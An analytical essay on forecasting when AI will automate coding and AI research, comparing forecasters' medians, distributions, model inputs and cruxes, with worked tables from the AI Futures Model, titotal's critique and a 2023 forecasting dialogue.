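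By November 2026, the forecast dates were near enough that small gaps between them mattered. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as expecting the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, in 2027 after all. thezvi disagreed with the AI Futures Project and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He said it would be surprising, without a slowdown, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. If "not far below" means 40% and "surprising" means a 20% chance, his probability rises 40 points during 2028 and reaches 50% around the end of March. A dispute about whether 2027 was more likely than not would then be a difference of a few months between medians. At 40 points a year, two people whose medians were six months apart would differ by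 about 20 points in the probability they gave for the same date, as would two people whose medians were two years apart at 10 points a year.

### The same median and different forecasts

Two forecasters can disagree even when the gap between their medians is zero. For example, both could have a median wait of four years, but one could have s = 0.5 and the other s = 1.5.

| | s = 0.5 | s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
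| Arrival within 1 year | 0.3% | 18% |
| Arrival between 1.8 and 8.8 years from now | 88% | 40% |
| Arrival after 10 years | 3% | 27% |

The first forecaster can safely ignore the possibility that the milestone arrives in the coming year. The second should prepare for that possibility, and also for the milestone still not having arrived a decade from now. Their curves cross twice, at 1.8 and 8.8 years, so the formula for equal widths doesn't apply, but the difference between the probabilities they assign to the period between the crossings gives a distance of 0.48. By this measure they are three times as far apart as the two forecasters with median waits of four and six years and s = 1.

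A chart of the cumulative curves would make the two forecasts look closer than they are. The chances they give for arrival by any single date differ by at most 24 points. The larger difference appears only in the chances they give for arrival between two dates. Kokotajlo made this kind of change in December 2025, when he widened his forecast without moving the median.

### How much of a gap is noise

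A median is also less stable than its precision suggests. In April, Greenblatt placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, but he soon withdrew the remark. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he says his dates had become moderately later over the previous week simply because he had thought about them a bit more.

Greenblatt still doesn't round his numbers. He expects that rounding to the nearest 5% or 10% would make his forecasts slightly worse, and he sees no conflict between this and expecting to change the numbers on further reflection. Rounding to the nearest 10% would erase the difference between two of his forecasts for the end of 2028. He gave a 30% chance that by then a leading AI company would be better off firing everyone who does AI research than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave perhaps 26% for the stricter milestone, at which firing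 them would slow the work by only about 5%. The four-point difference corresponds to about five months, because his curve for the easier milestone climbs by nearly ten points a year between the end of 2028 and his median in early 2031.

The steeper a forecast's curve, the less a given change in probability moves its median. If Kokotajlo had changed his January forecast for TED-AI by five points, his median would have moved by six or seven months. Ord's forecast is flatter. He gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and has a median of 2038, so his curve climbs by only about four points a year between those dates, and a five-point change would move his median by more than a year. A small revision by either person could therefore eliminate a one-year gap between two people with curves like Ord's. If their curves climbed by 40 points a year, a five-point change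 would move a median by only about six weeks, and a one-year gap would be hard to dismiss as noise.

Rounding medians to calendar years adds an error to the gap between them that is unrelated to what the forecasters believe. If one person says 2030 and the other 2031, and each true median is equally likely to fall anywhere in its year, there is a one in eight chance that the true gap is less than six months and a one in eight chance that it is more than eighteen. When two forecasts give only the year and are one year apart, it's better to ask for the months before looking for a cause.

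### Six numbers instead of one

Total variation distance finds the event on which two forecasts differ most, but that event may not matter for anyone's plans. After the August update, a reader suggested comparing Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates by the ratio of the waits, which had been growing. Lifland objected that if Kokotajlo's median were one day away and his own ten days away, they would still recommend much the same actions. With s = 1, the distance between such forecasts is 0.75, and nearly all of it concerns what happens this week. Lifland didn't think the difference in years was right either, because a year matters more when the milestone is close. He wanted a measure somewhere between the ratio and the difference.

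A small table can show how far apart two forecasts are without reducing the difference to one number. It should give each forecaster's probability of arrival within 1, 3 and 10 years, and the dates by which they put the chance of arrival at 10%, 50% and 90%. Readers can then look up the period that matters to their plans. The table below shows the August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

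| | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | about 40% | about 15% |
| Within 3 years | about 85% | about 45% |
| Within 10 years | about 99% | about 70% |
| 10% date | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% date | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 90% date | April 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland published the dates, but the probabilities are estimates interpolated from those dates. Kokotajlo's probabilities come from a lognormal with s = 0.85. Lifland's come from two lognormal halves that meet at his median, with s = 1.1 before it and s = 2 after it. Epoch AI also summarised published forecasts by both probability and date, and filled gaps with a gamma distribution, which is also right-skewed. It warned that this step was partly subjective and that it did not expect the filled-in values to match the forecasters' beliefs exactly.

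Lifland gives a 50% chance of arrival by January 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast reaches 90% three months later, so it takes almost no interpolation to put his chance by January 2030 close to 90%. Total variation distance can't be smaller than the difference in probability on any one event, so the distance between the two forecasts is nearly 0.4 or more. That is more than twice the distance between the invented forecasters with s = 1 and median waits of four and six years, although Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians are only two months further apart.

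## Tracing a gap in medians to model inputs and judgement

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model, so the gap between their medians can come only from their inputs and their adjustments to its output. In the December 2025 forecasts, the model gave late 2029 for the Automated Coder with Kokotajlo's inputs, and he kept that date. It gave late 2030 with Lifland's inputs, and he moved that date to mid-2032. Different inputs therefore explain about one year of the gap, and Lifland's adjustment about a year and a half.

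By April 2026 both men had changed their inputs, and the gap between their medians was two years. If Lifland was still adding a year and a half to the model's date, the model's dates for the two men were about six months apart. He may have been adding less, since the milestone was closer.

### How the model dates the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Model measures progress in effective compute, which multiplies computing power by the efficiency of training methods. If a company trains its next AI with twice the computing power and methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold.

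The model projects the growth of effective compute. The forecaster enters assumptions about how fast the leading company will add chips and staff, and about how much harder each further improvement in training methods will be to find. The model also includes a feedback effect, in which AI speeds up research as it takes over more of the coding.

The forecaster must also estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The milestone arrives when the projected curve reaches that level. The required level also affects the curve, because in the model AI takes over coding tasks gradually and finishes at that level. Lowering the requirement therefore brings the milestone forward in two ways. The curve has less far to rise, and it rises faster because AI automates more of the coding at every earlier point, which speeds up research.

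Nobody can measure the required level directly, so forecasters infer it from other trends. The December 2025 version used time horizons. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives.

To use time horizons, a forecaster estimates how the horizon grows with effective compute and what horizon an Automated Coder would need. The revenue method is similar, but the forecaster guesses how much the leading AI developer would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. For uplift, the forecaster enters today's uplift and its rate of growth. These determine how quickly AI is taking over coding tasks, and therefore the level of effective compute at which it will have taken over all of them.

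Each forecaster gives the three methods weights, and the model mixes the resulting distributions. Uplift, the group's preferred method, gets the most weight.

### Kokotajlo's uplift calculation

Lifland and colleagues also published a simplified uplift model with three inputs, which anyone can work by hand. It assumes that the excess of uplift over 1x doubles at a steady rate:

doublings needed = log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1)]

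waiting time = doublings needed × doubling time

Kokotajlo's August inputs are 2x today, 20x at the Automated Coder and a five-month doubling time. They give the 21-month wait calculated earlier, from mid-August 2026 to late May 2028. The table shows the result of changing his inputs one at a time and then all together.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
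| None | 4.25 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4.25 | 30 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift today of 1.5x | 5.25 | 26 months | October 2028 |
| Uplift at AC of 32x | 4.95 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| All three changes | 5.95 | 42 months | February 2030 |

No single change moves the date by more than nine months. Together they move it by more than 20 months. This is more than the sum of their separate effects because each of the extra doublings now takes seven months instead of five. Two people can therefore be almost two years apart without disagreeing much on any one input. The combined date is close to Lifland's August median of January 2030, but the changes are only illustrations, and his median also reflects other methods and his own adjustments. A forecaster who changed only the doubling time would have to nearly double it, to between nine and ten months, to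 get January 2030.

The 32x threshold in the table is the full model's figure in the median case. Kokotajlo entered 20x because the group thinks the true figure is a little lower. The full model does not account for people using AI on coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than humans.

The evidence about today's uplift allows a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. That figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, and METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. At the high end, Anthropic's survey of its own employees in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4x. If Kokotajlo had kept his other inputs the same, the simple model would have given the end of April 2030 with 1.04x and September 2027 with 4x.

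Estimates can vary this much even within one office. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff spent. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. These figures cover only tasks on which people used Claude Code, so they don't measure uplift across all of an engineer's work.

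The doubling time is just as uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the uplift above 1x grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to three and a half months because the AI in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of the long-term trend for Anthropic's models. But the 1.25x was a median among some of the company's heaviest users of Claude Code, while the 4x was a geometric mean. The calculation is also very sensitive to the earlier figure because it is close to 1x. If the true value had been 1.5x, the doubling time before that adjustment would have been 2.7 months instead of two.

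One reader doubted that uplift is the right thing to extrapolate, arguing in a comment to the AI Futures Project that how much AI speeds up a programmer doesn't show what it could do without one. The reply was that AI is taking over coding work continuously, so uplift is a valid sign of how close it is to doing all of it. The reader later thought the error could go either way, since managers might start asking AI directly for software well before uplift reached 32x, or the best programmers might pass 32x long before any manager asked AI directly. The 20x threshold is therefore a guess about how companies will organise their work as well as about the technology.

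### Time horizons and the shape of the curve

The AI Futures Project based its April 2026 update on time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of their current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Lifland had put this requirement at 125 years when the group launched its forecasting model in December.

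These requirements look very different, but how much they change the date depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose that today's best AI has an 80% horizon of one hour, a year of work is 2,000 hours, and the next doubling will take 4.5 months. The table compares steady doublings with doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from one hour | Wait with steady doublings | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
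|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.0 | 49 months | 31 months |
| 3 years | 12.6 | 56 months | 33 months |
| 125 years | 17.9 | 81 months | 38 months |
| Infinite | no finite number | never | 45 months |

Requiring a 125-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon adds 32 months to the wait if doublings are steady, but only about seven months if they accelerate. In the accelerating case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the waits form a geometric series (4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + ...) that sums to 4.5 / 0.1, and the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. Forecasters call this superexponential growth.

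The full model measures doublings against effective compute instead of time, so even under its exponential setting, doublings can come faster in calendar time as AI accelerates research. The choice of curve still has a large effect. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the input that controls the curve can move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In December 2025, Kokotajlo found that switching to exponential growth while keeping his other inputs moved the date five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030.

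Kokotajlo bases his case for superexponential growth on what a horizon means. If an AI has a one-week horizon, a company should use the AI for coding tasks that take much less than a week and hire a human for tasks that take much longer. He expects AI eventually to beat humans at tasks of every length. Its horizon would then be infinite under this definition, and steady doubling never produces an infinite horizon.

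In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, a reader who said he was a physicist objected that an AI is a finite system and so must have a finite horizon. He estimated that a software engineer's career contains about ten years of actual software engineering, so an AI that was reliable on ten-year tasks would already be superhuman. He added that chess programs passed human players long ago and still have finite ratings. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon need only mean that the AI can do things no human could do in any amount of time.

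Kokotajlo accepted that exponential growth with a lower required horizon was a reasonable view, and pointed out that the model can represent it. This makes the inputs hard to compare one by one, because very different settings can produce similar dates. In the table, steady growth with a required horizon of one year gives 49 months, and accelerating growth with an infinite required horizon gives 45.

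Time horizons have grown faster since 2024, which could be the start of superexponential growth. In the AI Futures Project's December post, Kokotajlo leaned against that reading because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, including benchmarks where nobody expects superexponential growth. He thought it more likely that companies had rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards for successful attempts, and would soon be unable to keep expanding it at that pace.

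The revenue method avoids arguments about infinite horizons but needs a forecast of the AI business. The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the model has the index rising by about 15 points a year. Together these figures imply roughly tenfold annual growth, but the group's median estimate for the present is five- to sevenfold because it expects a slowdown soon. At fivefold growth, revenue takes 17 months to multiply by ten. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. Several readers trusted this method least, because competition could hold revenue down even as AI improved, and generous financing could raise revenue without any improvement in AI.

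### One run and the median of many runs

The model can produce a forecaster's date from a single run with every input at its median, or from the median of many runs with inputs drawn at random from the forecaster's ranges. A reader of the August update noticed that the results differed. For Kokotajlo's inputs and the uplift method, the page explaining the model gave November 2027 for the Automated Coder and June 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. The medians of the simulated runs were October 2027 and November 2028.

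When a model has only one uncertain input, using the median of that input normally gives the median date. For example, if the doubling time in the simple uplift model is equally likely to be above or below five months, the date is equally likely to be after or before late May 2028. When several uncertain inputs interact, using their medians may not give the median date.

The Superhuman AI Researcher shows why, because it has two requirements, coding and research taste. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being met by June 2028. A single run with median inputs would have both met in June. But if the two are independent, the chance that both have been met by then is only 25%, so the median date for meeting both is later. The model links progress in coding to progress in research taste, which makes the effect smaller. The effect may partly explain why the simulated date for the Superhuman AI Researcher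 was five months later than the single run's date, although the simulated date for the Automated Coder was slightly earlier.

So two people who entered identical inputs could appear to disagree by five months if one quoted the single run and the other quoted the simulations. Both of the reader's dates for the Automated Coder are earlier than the simple model's May 2028 because the excess uplift in the full model doubles faster as AI gets close to automating all coding.

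### Adjusting the model's date

Forecasters then decide how far to trust the model's result. In January 2026 Lifland still added about a year and a half to the model's date for the Automated Coder, but his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. His adjustments brought the two milestones about three years closer together. Whether he seemed more or less cautious than his model depended on which milestone a reader compared.

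His doubts about mistakes and training data made him put the Automated Coder later. He put TED-AI earlier because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress once AI had taken over coding.

Lifland partly justified the later coding date by experience with the group's previous model. That model had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder, while he had said 2030, which he now thought looked more accurate. He corrected the new model by less because the group had tested it more thoroughly. This is weak evidence for a correction of a year and a half. It is a single case, and no superhuman coder existed when he wrote, so he could only judge his old forecast by his newer beliefs.

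Brendan Halstead, who wrote the August update with Kokotajlo and Lifland, adjusted probabilities instead of a date. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

Some of Halstead's considerations favoured an earlier date. Early results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 already matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers, which made human-level coding seem nearer too. He also expected companies to spend more on computing than the model assumed, because the group had not updated its spending figures since December. But he thought that weaknesses in AI's reasoning about what is true, or in its alignment with its users' aims, might limit uplift even as technical skill improved. Unknown problems also seemed to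 him more likely to delay the milestone than to hasten it.

Halstead turned his doubts about the time between the Automated Coder and TED-AI into rules. To allow for automated chip production, he capped this period in each simulated run at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, with equal probability. To allow for bottlenecks that the model omits, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum for the period. Someone who disagrees with these rules can change a number and rerun the simulation, which they couldn't do if he had only said that the model seemed too slow.

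Kokotajlo has mostly deferred to the model over his own intuition. In December his intuition favored an earlier date than the model's, but he decided that his intuition was probably wrong. In August he moved the model's date forward by only one month, because real events seemed to be following the *AI 2027* scenario at about 75% of its speed. He also narrowed his range slightly.

### Three forecasts from one structure in April 2025

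The group's earlier model is a similar case, with a third party involved. In *Timelines Forecast*, produced for *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) and FutureSearch, a team of forecasters, estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive. All assumed no large catastrophe, no government or self-imposed slowdown, and no serious disruption to supply chains. They used the same model structure, entered their own estimates, and then gave their overall views on the date.

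| | Median from the model | Own median |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2027 or 2028 | 2028 |
| Eli Lifland | 2027 or 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 |

The model gave Lifland and Jurkovic much the same dates, so most of the two years between their own medians came from judgement. The model's dates for Lifland and FutureSearch were at least four years apart. Judgement reduced that gap to three years, because Lifland moved his date further than FutureSearch moved its own. In December, his same habit of adding time widened his gap with Kokotajlo.

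FutureSearch's team consisted of two full-time forecasters, two contract forecasters and Dan Schwarz. Their median was later, but in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, Schwarz endorsed the joint forecast's statement that 2027 was among the most likely years in every model-based forecast. The forecasters agreed more about the early end of the range than their medians suggest.

### titotal's critique

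In mid-2025 a critic who writes under the name titotal argued that the structure of this model had determined its result. Titotal said that the structure had very little empirical validation, and that the assumption that time horizons would grow superexponentially had none. Titotal also said that the authors had picked one superexponential curve when others could fit the same few data points and give very different dates.

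The curve was so influential because it became infinite at a fixed time. In the table above, the accelerating curve reaches every time horizon within 45 months. A commenter on the dispute calculated that 40–45% of the 2025 model's runs reached an infinite horizon after 25 to 90 months, without counting any further speed-up from AI doing research. With so many runs ending that soon, the median was almost bound to fall within a few years, whatever horizon the forecaster thought a superhuman coder needed.

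Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about it, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He also defended superexponential growth on conceptual grounds, arguing that an AI that can do tasks lasting 100 years probably needs few new skills for tasks lasting 1,000 years, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require many. He had put the chance of superexponential growth at 45%. He thought that without it, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much lower but still above 10%.

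The authors conceded several smaller points and paid titotal a $500 reward for finding errors. They dropped an argument for superexponential growth that relied on the difference between companies' public and internal AI systems. They also apologised for a graph on social media that did not closely match a typical model run. Lifland agreed that the number of freely chosen inputs was a reason to distrust the forecast. He had tried not to choose inputs to fit his existing beliefs, but thought he had probably done so to some extent.

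He still considered the model the least bad one available and saw value in publishing it so that others could criticise and improve it. A commenter objected that if a model is very sensitive to small changes and its authors choose the inputs that feel right, they might as well draw the curve by hand. This objection goes too far, because a written model lets outsiders find specific errors, as titotal did. But the precision of its output can give readers too much confidence in the guesses behind it.

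The group's next model supported titotal's broader claim. With Lifland's median inputs, the 2025 time-horizon model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031, about five years after the January 2027 date. The AI Futures Project attributed about one year of that difference to revised inputs, mostly for time horizons, another to slower growth in chips and staff, and another to the computing power that experiments need, which the old model left out.

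The remaining two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before the milestone. The old model did not account for improvements getting harder to find, and a calculation error exaggerated how much early AI would speed up the work. titotal had also questioned this part of the model. Lifland replied that the speed-up seemed reasonable, but he had not had time to study that section of the critique closely. The choice of curve, which dominated the public argument, shifted the old model's forecast by 20 months, less than the mistakes about automated research did.

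### Whether agreement between users counts as evidence

Forecasters who use the same model share its mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who worked separately. Suppose the model's structure gives every user the same error, with a standard deviation of three years, and each user's inputs add an independent error with a standard deviation of one year. One user's date then has a typical error of √(3² + 1²), or 3.16 years. Averaging two users' dates only reduces this to √(3² + 1²/2), or 3.08 years. If all of their errors had been independent, averaging would have reduced it to 2.24 years.

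Similar reasoning applies to the August update, in which the three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without calculating the results first, and he reasonably took the agreement as some reason for more confidence, since revenue, uplift and time horizons come from different data and could have given different dates. But one person chose all the inputs, and all three methods use the same projection of effective compute. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift inputs.

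METR researcher Thomas Kwa tested the structure of the AI Futures Model by building a simpler version, with 8 inputs instead of the 33 in the December version. His model ignores time horizons and has AI approach full automation of AI research but never reach it. If AI can do a fraction f of the tasks, and does them so fast that only human work takes time, research labour becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as productive. It is therefore twice as productive when AI does half the tasks and 100 times as productive when AI does 99% of them.

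Kwa's median date for AI doing more than 99% of AI research and development was in 2032, and he concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. METR describes the inputs as educated guesses taken from other timelines models and asking around. The simpler model is therefore a good check on whether the result depends on superexponential growth or on the larger model's finer details, but it does little to test the assumptions both models share, such as how additional labour and computing power turn into better AI.

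After the August update, one reader was puzzled that Kokotajlo and Lifland had not persuaded each other, and said their continued disagreement gave him little reason to change his view. Another found it interesting that people with similar information expected such different speeds. The disagreement shows how much the date depends on inputs that nobody has measured well, but not how wrong the shared model might be. The three authors' August medians were within 26 months of each other, while the group's correction of its previous model had moved the date by five years.

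## Finding what forecasters disagree about

Kokotajlo and Lifland can compare inputs because they share a model. Most forecasters use different models or none, so they have no common inputs to compare. They can still look for a crux, a claim they disagree about that would substantially change at least one of their forecasts if it were settled. To do this, they can predict the same near-term events and explain what each result would imply.

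### What to ask

Two forecasters can look for the source of their disagreement by starting with things that will be known within a year or two, such as a benchmark score, a time horizon or a company's revenue. Each forecaster estimates how likely each result is, and how likely the milestone would be with and without that result. Both also say what they would have to observe to change their minds, since the best question may be one that nobody has listed.

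| Near-term predictions | Chance of the milestone given each result | What the forecasters disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Different | What the evidence means |
| Different | Same | The trend |
| Same | Same | Framing or judgement |

A forecaster's overall probability is the average of their probabilities given each result, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Two forecasters who agree on all of these numbers must therefore have the same overall probability. If their published medians still differ, as in the last row, the gap probably comes from wording, rounding or judgement.

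An event can be alarming without being a crux, an event that would change a forecaster's estimate of the larger risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a collection of data and code from a study of AI risk, includes forecasts by someone with the alias Eve, who put the chance of AI "doom" at 3%. Eve gave a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but would have kept the 3% estimate whether or not that happened.

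### A crux in numbers

Suppose Anna gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2029, and Ben gives 30%. They consider whether any AI will have an 80% time horizon of at least a month by the end of 2027. All the numbers are invented.

| | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Chance of the milestone after a yes | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| Chance of the milestone after a no | 40% | 18% | 22 points |
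| Overall chance of the milestone | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The overall chances follow from the other rows:

Anna: 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

Ben: 0.25 × 66% + 0.75 × 18% = 30%

A yes would close 16 of the 30 points, just over half the gap, and a no would close eight, about a quarter. If both curves rise by 15 points a year, a 30-point gap means their medians are about two years apart. A yes would reduce that to about 11 months and a no to about 18 months, if the slopes stayed the same.

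The table also shows how much of the gap comes from each kind of disagreement. If Ben accepted Anna's 50% chance of a yes but kept his other answers, his overall chance would rise to 42%, removing 12 of the 30 points. The other 18 come from their different views of what the result would mean. The split is slightly different if we start from Anna's forecast. With Ben's 25% chance of a yes, it would fall to 50%, removing 10 points.

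If Ben had given a 50% chance of a yes from the start, the gap would have been 18 points. It would have narrowed to 14 after a yes and widened to 22 after a no, an average of 18. In general, a question can be expected to reduce a disagreement between two people only if they also disagree about how likely each answer is. If they agree on that, any narrowing after one answer is offset, on average, by widening after the other.

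### The 2023 dialogue

In November 2023, the three forecasters in *AI Timelines* spent three hours in a written discussion, moderated by Oliver Habryka, looking for the cruxes of their disagreement. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil at Epoch. Their median estimates of the time until AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years, respectively.

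Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from a model that estimates how much computing power transformative AI needs and when developers will have it. Kokotajlo thought the requirement was lower, by a few factors of ten. They also considered how long developers could keep scaling up by spending more on available chips. After a few years, growth would slow because it would require more chip factories and data centres. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before that slowdown. Cotra expected the slowdown to begin after three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs by then.

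This slowdown can turn a moderate disagreement about computing power into a large one about dates. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year for four years, then tenfold every four years. A forecaster who thinks AI needs 10,000 times today's level will say four years. One who thinks it needs a million times today's level will say 12. Without the slowdown, the second answer would be six years.

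Cotra also expected more schlep, the participants' word for the tedious work of making a promising system useful. She had been surprised by how few good products had come from language models. Kokotajlo accepted that he had underestimated this work, but thought it would add a few years at most and that AI could soon do much of it. They agreed that they differed more about quantities than about how AI would develop. Cotra said it is hard to argue about whether a scenario deserves a probability of 25% or 50%. Evidence three times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false would be enough to move someone from 25% to 50%.

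Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how to allow for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Erdil said he would normally correct for it by multiplying the expected wait, while Kokotajlo was inclined to add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a measured trend, such as the growth in computer speeds. He said he could easily imagine the milestone being reached in 2025, and had already corrected his own forecast by roughly doubling that wait.

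Erdil's disagreement with the other two was partly about how far to trust the model. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think this kind of model had captured most of what mattered. He said he would more or less agree with Cotra if he were sure of that. But if the model was wrong, he saw no other clear path to AI of this kind and expected a much longer wait. His probability of such AI by Cotra's median date would therefore be about 25% plus half the probability he would give it if the model was wrong. The 27 years between their medians came largely from his doubts about the model, and no single benchmark result could settle those doubts.

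Erdil named an observation that would change his mind. Humans evolved to hunt on the savannah and can learn to run companies, whereas AI seemed much worse at transferring its abilities to unfamiliar tasks. Cotra asked him to imagine an AI that had trained on several kinds of video game, but never a first-person shooter, and became decent at one after about an hour of play. He said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards her view.

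Cotra would also have shortened her forecast if AI became very good at transfer, but she didn't think AI needed that ability to speed up its own development. She expected systems to become good at AI research by being trained specifically for it. Kokotajlo agreed, and did not regard transfer as a crux for himself. The same demonstration could therefore have changed Erdil's forecast a lot and Kokotajlo's very little.

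### Six stages to AGI

Near the end, Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario and asked what probability each person would give to AGI by 2027 if its stages happened. The scenario was a thought experiment, about a year faster than his median forecast.

| Stage and date in the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any stage | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 that can operate a computer | 50% | 28% | 6% |
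| 2. Mid-2024: a popular assistant that works unattended | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model that plays some games decently at the first attempt | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Mid-2025: an AI co-worker for millions, said to double AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI doing basically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Mid-2026: superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

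Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil started from very different probabilities but thought the first four stages would be similarly strong evidence. If those stages had come true, Kokotajlo's odds would have risen ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's about sevenfold. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities would still have grown from 44 percentage points to 60.

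Between stages 4 and 5, Erdil's odds rise more than fortyfold, while the other two forecasters' odds roughly double. His 95% at stage 5 surprised Cotra, who thought that AI could automate AI research without being able to do everything else. Erdil explained that he had imagined an AI capable of nearly all the work of running an AI company. If it could do only the research, his estimate would be far below 95% and might hardly differ from his stage 4 estimate. His apparent agreement with Kokotajlo depended on an ambiguous sentence and hid one of their most important differences.

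Erdil warned at the time that the stages were too vague to judge. A few years later, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached stage 4, some months behind the scenario's schedule. A reader pointed out that the three forecasters had said their probabilities would be 90%, 75% and 30% at that stage, and guessed that all of them were now below those numbers. Erdil was indeed below his. He could no longer remember how he had understood stage 4 and concluded that he must have pictured something more impressive. He thought progress had been faster than he expected in 2023, but not by enough to justify moving from 6% to 30% as he had promised.

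Kokotajlo and Erdil later looked for a clearer test over dinner. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. By his account, he thought AI assistants would probably let him carry out most of them within four years, without human engineers, while Erdil thought they probably wouldn't within 15. Erdil would move towards Kokotajlo's view if it happened within four years, and Kokotajlo towards Erdil's if it didn't. This is a much better crux than the six stages, because they disagree strongly about the answer and would both learn from it. But someone must still decide what counts as "most" of the ideas.

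### What held up

In a review written around the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought the dialogue had held up well and most of its disputes, including those over transfer and reliability, were still open. He judged Kokotajlo's scenario somewhat too aggressive for 2024, but progress had been much faster than in the scenario Erdil thought typical. Erdil had imagined an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after perhaps five years, and individual AI companies earning about $30 billion a year after ten. Greenblatt expected the medal after less than two years and the revenue after about three.

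Cotra agreed about the open disputes and said that her dates had become much earlier, close to Greenblatt's. She had funded several tests of AI agents on tasks that took experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected AI to master them in two or three years, but it seemed on course to take half as long. The commenters disagreed about what one cybersecurity test measured. One doubted that AI could already do such long tasks, since the models failed at nearly everything on the test that took humans more than 40 minutes. The reply was that those times came from the fastest professional teams, so ordinary specialists would need longer.

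Cotra had also expected AI assistants that could book flights and do simple shopping, and these had not appeared in a form she would use. She said her dates would have been as early as Kokotajlo's if she had seen both the assistants and the faster test results. Kokotajlo agreed that the assistants were missing but thought this was weak evidence about 2027. He expected AI to become useful first for programming and AI research, with widely useful assistants coming only a year or two before superintelligence.

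Cotra added that she now deferred heavily on timelines to Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who knew the arguments and had more practical experience with AI than she did. Her agreement with Greenblatt is therefore not independent support for his dates.

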